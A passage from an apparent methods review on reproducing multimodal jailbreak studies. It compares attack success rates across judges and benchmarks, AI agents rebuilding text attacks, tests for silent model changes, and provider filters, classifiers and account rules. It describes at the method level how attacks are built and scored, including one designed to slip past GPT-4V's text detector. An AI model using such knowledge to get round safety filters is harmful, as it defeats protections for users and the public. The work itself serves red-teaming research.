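| Gong and colleagues | Human judges | 84.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama Guard, an open safety classifier | 25.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 84.0% |
| Weng and colleagues | HarmBench's open classifier | 50.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | Minimum scores for harm, relevance and detail | 15.5% |

The requests also differed, and LLaVA-1.5 comes in more than one size. But Weng and colleagues' two rows report scores for the same answers, so the choice of judge alone changed the rate by 33.5 points.

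The judge may also explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 examples, and Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed the same share of Gong and colleagues' successes, their 84.0% would fall to about 33%, which is not far above 25.9%. Their 34% on GPT-4V would fall to about 13%, still far above the 0.07% that Chen and colleagues measured. So the judge could account for most of the drop on the open model, but something else must have contributed on GPT-4V. These estimates are rough because Llama Guard's error rate may well be different on answers to image attacks.

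JailbreakBench fixes most of these choices for text. It has 100 requests, set system prompts, a limit of 150 tokens per answer and a temperature of zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. It leaves the attack code to each submitter but stores the finished prompts and the models' answers, so a later team can resend the prompts or rescore the answers. The benchmark doesn't cover images or sound.

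MMJ-Bench applies the idea to images. Weng and colleagues ran six attacks and four defences on the same 200 requests and six open models, and scored every answer with both GPT-4 and HarmBench's classifier. The strongest type of attack depended on the judge. Two attacks that put the harmful content into a newly made picture had the highest average success according to GPT-4, but every attack that optimised an image beat all the attacks of that type according to the classifier. A paper that used only one of these judges could have confidently drawn either conclusion. Weng and colleagues tested no closed models as targets, so their harness has never been used on a target that changes.

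OmniSafeBench-MM, from December 2025, is a toolbox of 13 image attacks and 15 defences. Jia and colleagues used it to test 10 open and 8 closed models. They count an attack as successful only if the answer reaches a minimum score on each of three measures: how harmful it is, how closely it follows the request and how detailed it is. On GPT-5, the eight attacks that need no access to the weights each succeeded less than 16% of the time.

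A second team would still have trouble repeating some of those tests. Jia and colleagues list `Claude-Sonnet-4-20250514` with its date, but they list GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without dates. For another closed model, Doubao-Seed, the main results table and the appendix differ by up to 1.2 points on the same attack. The difference is small, but it came from one team using one harness.

For audio, Kumar and colleagues cite a shared test suite, Jailbreak-AudioBench. Researchers also continue to release new image benchmarks, including *MMJailBench* (August 2026). Results are comparable only when they come from the same benchmark.

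### Thirty text attacks rebuilt from their papers

If the original files are missing and no harness includes the attack, the team has to rebuild it. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes how AI agents rebuilt 30 text attacks, 22 using the original authors' code and 8 from the paper alone. One agent read the paper and wrote a detailed plan, a second turned the plan into code, and a third compared the code with the plan and sent it back if anything was missing. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

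The developers then tested each attack against one result from its paper, using the same test set, the same named model and, where feasible, the same judge. On average, the new ASR was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one, which looks like an almost perfect match.

The average hides a good deal, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. Individual gaps ran from −16 to +20 points, and the mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction, was 5.7. That is the better guide to what a team should expect from a single rebuild. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating from the rates leaves the average at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

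Attacks rebuilt from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below the published success rates, and those rebuilt with the code averaged 2.0 points above them. The developers also rebuilt five of the attacks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one complicated attack, the code added 48.6 points. The developers included the attacks with the largest gains, so these five were not a random sample. Even so, they show how a team could follow a paper in good faith, get half the published rate and wrongly conclude that the provider had fixed the problem.

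The procedure also favoured agreement. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, a more thorough agent looked for mistakes and repaired the code, and the developers kept the new version only if it scored at least as well. Six attacks went through this process, and their average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. Four attacks overshot by more than 10 points, but no agent checked them for mistakes. Undoing the repairs would move the overall average to roughly −1.5, so the bias is not large enough to overturn the result.

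A larger worry is that agreement with the published results may not mean the code reproduces the original attacks faithfully. The developers attribute the biggest overshoot, +20 points, partly to stronger retries in their version, which make it a somewhat different attack. The 13.5-point gap mentioned earlier was also an overshoot, even though the code kept the original prompts almost word for word. For three attacks, GPT-4o replaced the human judges of the original study. The results table also lists most targets only as "GPT-4" or "GPT-4o", so a change in the model could have offset an error in the code and produced a match.

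The result also depended on the tools used to rebuild the attack. When the developers gave planning to a different AI model, Kimi-K2.5, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. The paper, the code and the named target were the same each time. A low success rate in a rebuild may therefore only mean that somebody misread the paper.

*Jailbreak Foundry* is decent evidence that careful rebuilding usually gets within about 10 points of the reported results for text attacks, but it doesn't justify expecting the same for images or audio. The planning agent could copy a text template directly from an attack's paper, while an image attack may depend on a file the paper doesn't include. The developers say that covering image attacks would require new kinds of input and suitable judges.

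### Public test files and closed judges

One weakness of harnesses is that providers can read them too. A company can train its next model on the public test files or block them, as Vela's invented provider does.

A likely example is the fall in attack success to about 5% on GPT models, described earlier, which followed the release of JailbreakBench's files. The attack adds a string of optimised text to each request. Chao and colleagues first measured its success rate at 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, so the whole fall must have been on GPT-3.5. The harness listed that model as `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`, a dated snapshot. If the second test used the same snapshot, either a safety layer in front of the model changed or the snapshot itself did.

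Harness developers can keep some of their files private or make new ones for each round of tests. Either approach protects the score from memorised files but makes it harder for outsiders to check. A sensible compromise is to run the public files alongside a fresh batch, which helps show whether the provider has only blocked the public ones.

The model that judges the answers can also change. Chao and colleagues found that GPT-4 and an open model, Llama-3-70B, agreed with human experts about equally often (90.3% and 90.7%). They chose the open model, partly because GPT-4 was "subject to change". Many later studies used closed judges instead. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and *Jailbreak Foundry* uses GPT-4o as the judge in its standard comparison of ten models. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the targets, so an update could change both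 the answers and the verdicts.

A closed judge reintroduces the problem the harness was meant to solve. If the judge becomes stricter, every attack appears weaker on every model, including open models that haven't changed. After GPT-4o shuts down in January, outsiders normally won't be able to repeat the scoring as published in studies that used it as the judge.

An open judge avoids this, but it can still judge poorly, as Llama Guard's misses show. It also isn't perfectly stable. Chao and colleagues found that success rates changed by 1 to 3 points when they used a hosting company's copy of some open models instead of running them locally.

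A team that has to use a closed judge can at least check for changes by having it grade the same saved answers at the start and end of the study. Differences larger than the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation mean the judge has changed. Chao and colleagues' 300 examples are useful for this because they are public and the jailbreak answers come with human verdicts. The examples contain only text, but so do most answers to image attacks, and spoken replies can be transcribed.

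## Testing whether the model behind a name has changed

If an attack succeeds far less often when a team repeats it on a model with the same name, the provider may have changed the model. The team can check for this without sending any attacks.

The tests for this all ask whether answers collected at two times come from the same distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set up the problem for language models. Slightly simplified, the two hypotheses are:

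H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for all the chosen prompts

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one of them

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and P and Q give the probability of each answer on the earlier and later dates. The team keeps H₀, the assumption that nothing has changed, unless the two sets of answers differ by more than they normally would by chance. One changed answer isn't enough to reject H₀, because most systems generate text partly at random.

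### A baseline from the original date

The test needs answers from the time of the original study, and most jailbreak papers don't supply them.

With a baseline, researchers can test whether a model's behaviour has changed, as one fairness study did. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile and decide how much to invest. The dated snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` answered 5,400 of these requests on 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later, with byte-identical prompt files. In 2026 the model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its 2025 size, and the overall pattern of biases was significantly different.

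The comparison was possible only because the 2025 answers existed, but the script that collected them didn't save the model name the API returned. The script is therefore the only evidence of which model answered. It also left most settings at OpenAI's defaults, which OpenAI could have changed. Facchini hypothesized a change after collecting both sets of answers, and treats a change in how OpenAI serves the model as an interpretation, not an established cause.

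If the researchers in a jailbreak study made ten attempts at each request and saved every answer, they have about as much text per prompt as Gao and colleagues' test needs, and those answers may serve as an unplanned baseline. The new team can send the same inputs ten times each and compare the wording of the old and new answers, regardless of how any judge scored them. Benchmark scores published at the time are a cruder substitute because small differences in settings can also change them.

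If no record of the model's behavior survives from the original date, no test of today's model can show whether it has changed since. The team can still run a baseline test before its own experiments and repeat it afterwards. Comparing the results may show whether the system changed during the new study, though it won't explain the old result.

### Rerunning a benchmark or comparing sampled text

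The most familiar approach is to run the same benchmark on the model twice. This is easy to understand but uses a lot of tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called DailyBench that tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large differences in test results between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were explicitly different versions, so the comparison can't show that a fixed version drifted, although Facchini cites it as evidence that providers change a model while it is in service.

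Instead of marking answers right or wrong, Gao and colleagues compare their wording. They send the same prompts on both dates, sample several answers to each, and count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

MMD = (average match within the old answers) + (average match within the new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

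Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also match at 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, which suggests a change. (The real calculation also rescales the counts.)

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. The alterations included compressing the model's weights and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. In a pool of 13 models, the test detected every swap except some between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

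Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those generated from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been. Each check cost less than a dollar. But the researchers could download the weights and generate reference answers whenever they liked, which outsiders can't do for a closed model.

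*You've Changed* (2025) compares simpler features of the text, such as word counts and the share of words longer than six characters. Some tests need a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that ranks each word from the API against the local copy's probabilities.

### Log probability tracking, step by step

Sampled text is an inefficient source of information. The user normally sees only the token the model picked, but some APIs also return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these to detect changes from very short exchanges:

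1. Send a prompt of about one token. They use the letter "x".
2. Request one token of output, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20.
3. Repeat the call several times on each date, because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. The laboratory tests used ten calls per date.
4. If a token is missing from one response's list, assign it the lowest logprob on that list. Its true value can't be higher.
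5. Average each token's logprob separately for each date.
6. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average those differences.

The result is the test statistic:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the responses, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average logprobs of token i on the earlier and later dates.

In this invented example, a team makes four calls in March and four in September, and the responses contain three tokens.

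| Token | Average in March | Average in September | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "I" | −1.50 | −1.30 | 0.20 |
| "It" | −3.00 | −3.30 | 0.30 |

So S = (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20.

To judge whether 0.20 is large, the team runs a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "March" and "September" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an S just as large. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. If every response was within 0.04 of its month's average, only two divisions reach 0.20, the real one and the real one with its labels swapped. The p-value is the share of divisions with an S at least as large as the real one, which is 2/70, or about 0.03. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the team would conclude that something had changed.

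With ten calls per date there are 184,756 possible divisions, and software tries a random selection of them.

### Detection scores and costs

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five small open models and made 58 altered versions of each by giving the model a little extra training (fine-tuning), deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

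| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Cost of comparing two dates once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (100 algebra questions) | 0.878 | $332 | about $0.75 |
| Sampled text (25 prompts) | 0.670 | $146 | about $0.33 |
| Log probabilities (one prompt) | 0.915 | $0.14 | about $0.0003 |

The yearly costs are Chauvin and colleagues' figures at GPT-4.1 prices, and the last column applies those prices to their token counts.

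The cost advantage is beyond doubt, but the lead over the benchmark is less certain than it looks because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). Sampled text scored poorly partly because many of the changes were tiny, some of them a single step of fine-tuning. Replacing one snapshot with another would probably be far easier to detect.

A team that only needs to compare two dates can afford any of the three. The low price matters more for monitoring hundreds of models continuously, which could supply the baselines that jailbreak papers lack.

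### 189 endpoints over four months

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from ten providers and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can compress it, replace it or run it on different software, even though anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

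| Provider | Endpoints | Combined observation time | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 |
| The other seven | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 |

Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

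The OpenAI result is decent evidence against the common suspicion that providers quietly alter dated snapshots. At the whole group's average rate of 0.86 changes a year, OpenAI's endpoints should have changed about six times. One of the steady series, from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, had no detected change between June and December 2025. Over the same months, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in `gpt-4o` on Azure. That name has no date, so Microsoft may have pointed it to a newer version.

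Despite the zero, OpenAI's snapshots may sometimes change, because a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year could produce none in 6.9 years. The field monitoring was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift of 0.20 in the invented example wouldn't have counted. They also compared each day with the one before, so they could have missed a slow change.

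Evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. Facchini's GPT-4.1 result concerns a dated OpenAI snapshot, although most of the year it covers came after Chauvin and colleagues stopped monitoring. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August, under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. The study measured how the format of a moral question affects the answer. With the model's reasoning turned off, the effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of rewording the verb was −0.273 both times, so an overall average could have hidden the change.

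The model also began to refuse two veterinary questions in the test set, which is more relevant to jailbreak research. Two questions are very little evidence, and the halved effect comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts. The study couldn't identify the cause. Anthropic's documentation allows for changes in the systems around the model, including its safety classifiers, but describes their effects as "minor differences".

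Most likely, the weights of dated snapshots usually stay the same, but the behaviour users see can change. That is only partly reassuring for a jailbreak study, because a small change in the surrounding system could turn an answer into a refusal.

Undated names are less reliable. Facchini notes that from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google documented the switch.

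### Models that don't return log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but only 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also restrict access further. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

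*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses few tokens and needs only the text of the answer. It relies on what the paper calls border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation decide between them, so repeated calls give different answers. Even a very small change to the model can break the tie, and then every call gives the same answer.

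The researchers find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They send up to five of these prompts 50 times each to get a baseline, and later send each one three more times. On an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best competing method that used only text (Gao and colleagues' test at a temperature of zero) scored 0.61, and it needed $67 to reach 0.88.

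The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days, including the developers' own endpoints for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. This is better support than the 2025 monitoring had, since no provider confirmed a change then.

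The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate study, the researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. When they searched for endpoints to monitor, they found no border inputs on Google's preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, even after 15,000 requests. The method is also designed for very low temperatures, which users can't set on GPT-6 Astra or, as Facchini found, on Claude Fable 5.1. For models like these, comparing longer samples of text is probably the best option, though it costs more and misses small changes.

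### Resellers and partial substitution

Several audits from 2026 test whether a reseller provides the model it advertises. They compare the reseller's model with a reference available now, so they don't need an old baseline. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of the advertised model's knowledge. Of the 28 unofficial endpoints it checked, 7 didn't match their reference, and most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. A jailbreak study that bought access from such a reseller may have attacked a different model from the one it names.

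A mismatch doesn't always mean a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases where the same model used a different level of reasoning effort. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns about the same problem, because an honest provider may choose different settings from the auditor's. Its own test requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

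A provider may also replace the model for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore estimates the share of requests that go to another model. Partial changes can happen by accident too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites three bugs at Anthropic in 2025 as an example of behaviour changing behind a stable address. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If each call has an independent 16% chance of being affected, ten calls will miss the fault about one time in six. Spreading the calls over several days helps, since a fault may come and go.

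### Changes that text probes miss

The closed-model checks described so far use only text, but a multimodal jailbreak also depends on how the system handles an image or a recording. A team monitoring GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the prompt "x" would probably not have noticed when OpenAI fixed the image bug in those models in September 2026.

Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, which studies how to recognise whether one image-reading model derives from another. Many such models share a language model but differ in their image encoder or image training, so methods developed for text models could wrongly identify two of them as the same. Those methods examined the models' internals rather than sending text to an API, but text prompts probably have the same problem, because a test of the language part reveals little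 about the rest of the model.

The test also misses changes to safety filters. A harmless one-token prompt gives a filter nothing to block, so a provider could make its image filter much stricter without changing S.

Apps are even harder to monitor because they don't return logprobs or let the user set the temperature. A team can compare sampled answers from a fresh account, which has no memory of earlier chats, but someone has to enter the prompts by hand unless the provider allows automation.

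### A fixed set of harmless images and recordings

Researchers can fill part of the gap by sending the same harmless images and recordings on a schedule and checking whether the answers change. Gao and colleagues' test should work for this with little change, because it only needs repeated text answers to fixed inputs, and an input can include a picture. Gao and colleagues left other types of media to future work. Chauvin and colleagues included some models that read images, such as Pixtral 12B, but sent them only text.

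A useful set might have 20 images and 10 recordings. The images could include photographs, small print and charts in several sizes and file formats, since a change in resizing might affect only some of them. The recordings could repeat a few sentences in different voices, with and without background noise. Each file needs a fixed question, ideally one the model sometimes gets wrong. If the model always reads a sign correctly, the image system could get somewhat worse without changing the answer.

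The test could also include a few innocent questions that the model occasionally refuses, such as one about the dose on a photographed medicine packet. Like the veterinary questions, they could show a change in refusals without any attack material.

The team would send exactly the same 30 files every week, perhaps ten times each, and save the answers with the date and any model name the system returns. Those 300 weekly calls are manageable through an API, but in an app, five files may be more realistic. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year, so after any positive result the team should repeat the test with new calls before concluding that the model has changed.

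Harmless files are easy to share, so researchers could publish the whole set, and several groups could run it on different accounts and in different countries. If those groups also published the model's answers, later jailbreak studies would have a baseline even when the original authors hadn't kept one.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of such a set with images, and probably not with recordings either. So it isn't clear how many files or calls are needed to detect a realistic change. Researchers could find out on open models by altering the image encoder or the resizing step and checking whether the answers change enough to notice, much as Chauvin and colleagues did with text.

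Even a good set of prompts would detect some changes better than others. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Retraining a model to resist image attacks might likewise change its answers about signs and charts, but adding a filter that blocks only attack images would not.

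## Telling the model's behaviour apart from filters and preprocessing

An assistant can fail to answer a forbidden request because the model refused it, because a filter stopped the exchange, or because the image or recording reached the model in a form it couldn't interpret. Most published success rates count all of these as failed attacks. That makes the rates hard to check later, since a provider can replace a filter without changing the model.

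### The text detector in front of GPT-4V

Gong and colleagues' image attack had a 34% success rate on GPT-4V and averaged 82.5% on six open models. They attributed the gap to a text detector in OpenAI's system. The gap is larger than it looks, because the attack had ten tries per request on GPT-4V and five on the open models.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from images, then gave that text a moderation score. The card calls this "one mitigation", so there may have been others. OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse requests that mix words and pictures. In internal tests after that training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI credited the training and the filters together with reaching its target of refusing 100% of a set of screenshots.

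So the 34% measured a trained model, a text detector and possibly other filters together. Gong and colleagues' tests suggest that the detector may not explain the whole gap. They ran a free OCR tool on their images, and it recognised the text 89% of the time on average. But when they passed the extracted text to OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged only 30% as harmful. If the detector inside GPT-4V had stopped the same 30%, and the model had otherwise behaved like the open ones, the attack would still have succeeded about 58% of the time (70% of 82.5%). Either OpenAI's internal detector was stricter than its public tool, or GPT-4V refused more often than the open models did, or both.

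Gong and colleagues also tried a modified attack, designed with the detector in mind, which succeeded on 70% of requests with five tries each. That figure is the success rate of a second attack on the same whole system, so it doesn't isolate the model's own weakness, and the 36-point difference doesn't isolate the detector's contribution. The modified attack used different images and different accompanying text, so it gave the model a different task, which the model might have been more or less likely to do. The detector was still running and may have caught some of the inputs, and any filter on the answers was still running too.

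The GPT-4o results are another reason for caution. The original attack succeeded 48% of the time and the modified one 62%, a difference of 14 points instead of 36. The detector might have been weaker on GPT-4o, or GPT-4o might have handled the two kinds of input differently. All four percentages are also imprecise because the test sets were small.

Researchers can measure a safety layer's effect on an open model by adding the layer and keeping everything else the same. Gong and colleagues did this with a system prompt that told the model to check images for harmful text. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on a version of MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA. Only OpenAI could have run that comparison on GPT-4V.

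### Filters, account rules and routing as of late 2026

Providers now document many more of these layers, presumably because developers need to handle them in their software. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with safety classifiers that can decline a request. A classifier may act before the model starts writing or partway through the answer. Streaming classifiers like these date back to the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

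The checks on the Fable models are deliberately broad. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they catch a large fraction of biology questions that have both good and bad uses, including questions about drug design. A test set with many biology requests may therefore get a low success rate on Fable even if the attack is good. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and the app's memory, so a test in the app can fail because of something the tester never typed.

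When a classifier blocks a Fable request in the app, the app by default sends the request to an Opus model, stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, and shows a notice explaining the switch. The API switches models only if the developer asks for it. So if two teams send the same image to "Fable 5.1", the team using the app may get an answer from Opus, while the team using the API may get an empty response.

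When a developer turns this fallback on, Anthropic stores a record of which model answered a conversation for about an hour, and sends later turns to that model without trying the requested one. It recognises a conversation by a hash of its content, so it might also send an exact repeat of an attack to that model. A team that wants to measure Fable should leave fallback off.

The same model name can have different filters depending on which company's API serves it. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models in its own apps and API, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". Until those versions were updated, two teams using different providers could have tested the same model on the same day and encountered different classifiers.

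Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes default safety settings on nearly all the OpenAI models that Azure hosts. These settings include filters, blocklists and "prompt transformation", and customers can adjust the filters separately for prompts and answers. A paper that attacked GPT-4o on Azure without reporting these settings describes only part of the system it tested.

Some rules apply to the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs more checks, or permanently block the identifier that a developer assigns to one user. At present it restricts identifiers mainly over biology and chemistry. The page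 doesn't specify how many requests count as "repeatedly".

A jailbreak test sends high-risk requests repeatedly, which can lead the provider to treat the account differently partway through the test. If a team sends its requests in a fixed order, the last category may look safest only because the provider had flagged the account by then. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research and that it may limit access while it reviews the activity.

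A flagged account may also get a different model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's programming tool Codex rerouted suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2 and could reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags. The response's model field showed the switch.

Some accounts instead face looser restrictions. OpenAI runs an access programme for cybersecurity work, and approved users can get fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Astra. A security laboratory with this approval and a university group without it could attack the same model and accurately report different success rates.

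### Voice filters, inferred and documented

The 2024 study *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* found signs of a filter that OpenAI had not disclosed. When the researchers played well-known text jailbreaks aloud to the ChatGPT app, it usually gave a short refusal. They then paired the jailbreak texts with harmless questions such as "What is the result of 1 + 1?", and most of the texts still got similar refusals.

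The arithmetic question is a good control because its answer is harmless, so something must have reacted to the jailbreak text around it. The researchers suggested a hidden safeguard that recognises known jailbreak prompts. That is plausible, especially if the app was still transcribing speech before a text model answered, because an ordinary text filter could then have caught the prompt. But OpenAI could also have trained the model to refuse such prompts, and the user would have heard much the same reply.

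OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes several voice filters. OpenAI ran its text moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked some kinds of harmful speech. Another classifier checked during the answer whether the model was still using its assigned voice, and the system ended the conversation if it wasn't. About 4% of that classifier's alarms in English were false. OpenAI also admitted that its moderation might disconnect more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. A study that compared languages and counted every disconnection as a failed attack could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model itself was safer in, for example, French than in English.

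The current voice system, GPT-Live, can intervene in more ways. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both speakers during the conversation. If these checks detect something unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. When GPT-Live passes a question to a text model, that model's safeguards also apply.

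Steering is the hardest of these to measure. OpenAI says its safeguards can steer the model towards a safer response while it is speaking, and a listener might mistake the change for the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's developer guide, *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, describes signals for when moderation cuts off speech or ends a session, but none for steering.

OpenAI's internal and external red teamers tested GPT-Live's safety training with the system-level protections switched off. Outsiders who buy ordinary access can't do that, so it's harder for them to separate the model's behaviour from the effects of those protections.

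### Images and recordings that arrive altered

Preprocessing can make an attack fail without any safety measure being involved. Image size limits differ between models. Anthropic's API can resize an image that is too large, but a developer can set `oversized_image` to `error` to make the API reject it instead. Rejection is much better for a reproduction because the tester learns immediately that the model can't take the original file, instead of getting a puzzling zero success rate later.

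How much altering an image weakens an attack depends on the attack. Gong and colleagues added heavy random noise to their images of text, and the success rate fell by at most six percentage points on three open models. The noise also reduced each model's score on 30 ordinary image questions by one or two correct answers. Resizing would probably do more harm to an attack that relies on tiny pixel changes, since it recalculates the pixels.

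When developers send a file to an OpenAI model with `detail` set to `auto`, the system decides how finely to render the pages. According to OpenAI's documentation, `auto` means high-quality rendering from GPT-5.6 onwards. A team that reruns an old script on GPT-5.6, changing only the model's name, may therefore also change the images the model receives. Setting `detail` to `low` or `high` avoids this.

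Audio goes through more processing. OpenAI's Realtime API for speech models can filter noise from a recording before the model receives it, though this is off by default. Microsoft lists noise reduction and echo cancellation as built-in features of its Voice live API. Noise reduction could matter a lot for attacks that add a sound effect to a spoken request, because it might remove part of the effect.

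The system also has to detect when the speaker has finished. With the Realtime API's volume-based detection, half a second of silence ends the turn by default, and shorter settings make the model more likely to respond during a pause. When that happened in the 2024 voice study, the attempt failed, but such failures don't show that the model would have refused.

A transcript can't establish exactly what the model received. According to OpenAI, a separate model produces the transcripts in its Realtime API, and developers should treat them as guidance rather than a precise record of the speech model's input. The transcription models also change, and OpenAI plans to shut down five of them, including `whisper-1`, on 26 February 2027.

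GPT-Live allows a better check. If the developer turns on storage, OpenAI keeps a recording for 30 days, with the user's audio in the left channel and the model's in the right. Comparing the left channel with the file the team played should reveal a missing beginning or a bad connection, but it may not reveal processing that happens later.

When a GPT-Live session has used more than 90% of its context window (the amount of conversation the model can take in at once), the system starts a replacement voice engine with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, some of it possibly summarized. The default window holds 128,000 tokens, so an attack that builds up over a long voice conversation could lose most of its earlier steps.

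OpenAI and Anthropic document all of these, but a user who doesn't reread the documentation may miss them. Users usually find out about an unannounced change only afterwards, if at all, as they did with the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### Counting four outcomes instead of one

Outsiders can't switch the layers off, but they can record more than success or failure. Four counts are enough for most studies:

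- **Blocked:** a documented signal shows that a filter or an account rule stopped the exchange.
- **Refused:** the reply declines the request, and there is no such signal.
- **Misread:** the reply shows that the request didn't get through, for example because it describes the wrong text or answers only half of a recording.
- **Answered:** the reply addresses the request. The judge then decides whether it contains forbidden content.

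The misread count would have helped interpret one of Gong and colleagues' results. Plain text questions, with no attack, succeeded only 8.2% of the time on CogVLM, the lowest rate of the six open models. The reviewers noticed that CogVLM mostly wasn't refusing. It often replied that the image didn't contain the information, although there was no image. They reasonably counted these replies as harmless. When the same requests were given as pictures, which CogVLM handled better, the success rate was 87%.

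The table shows how to treat the main documented signals.

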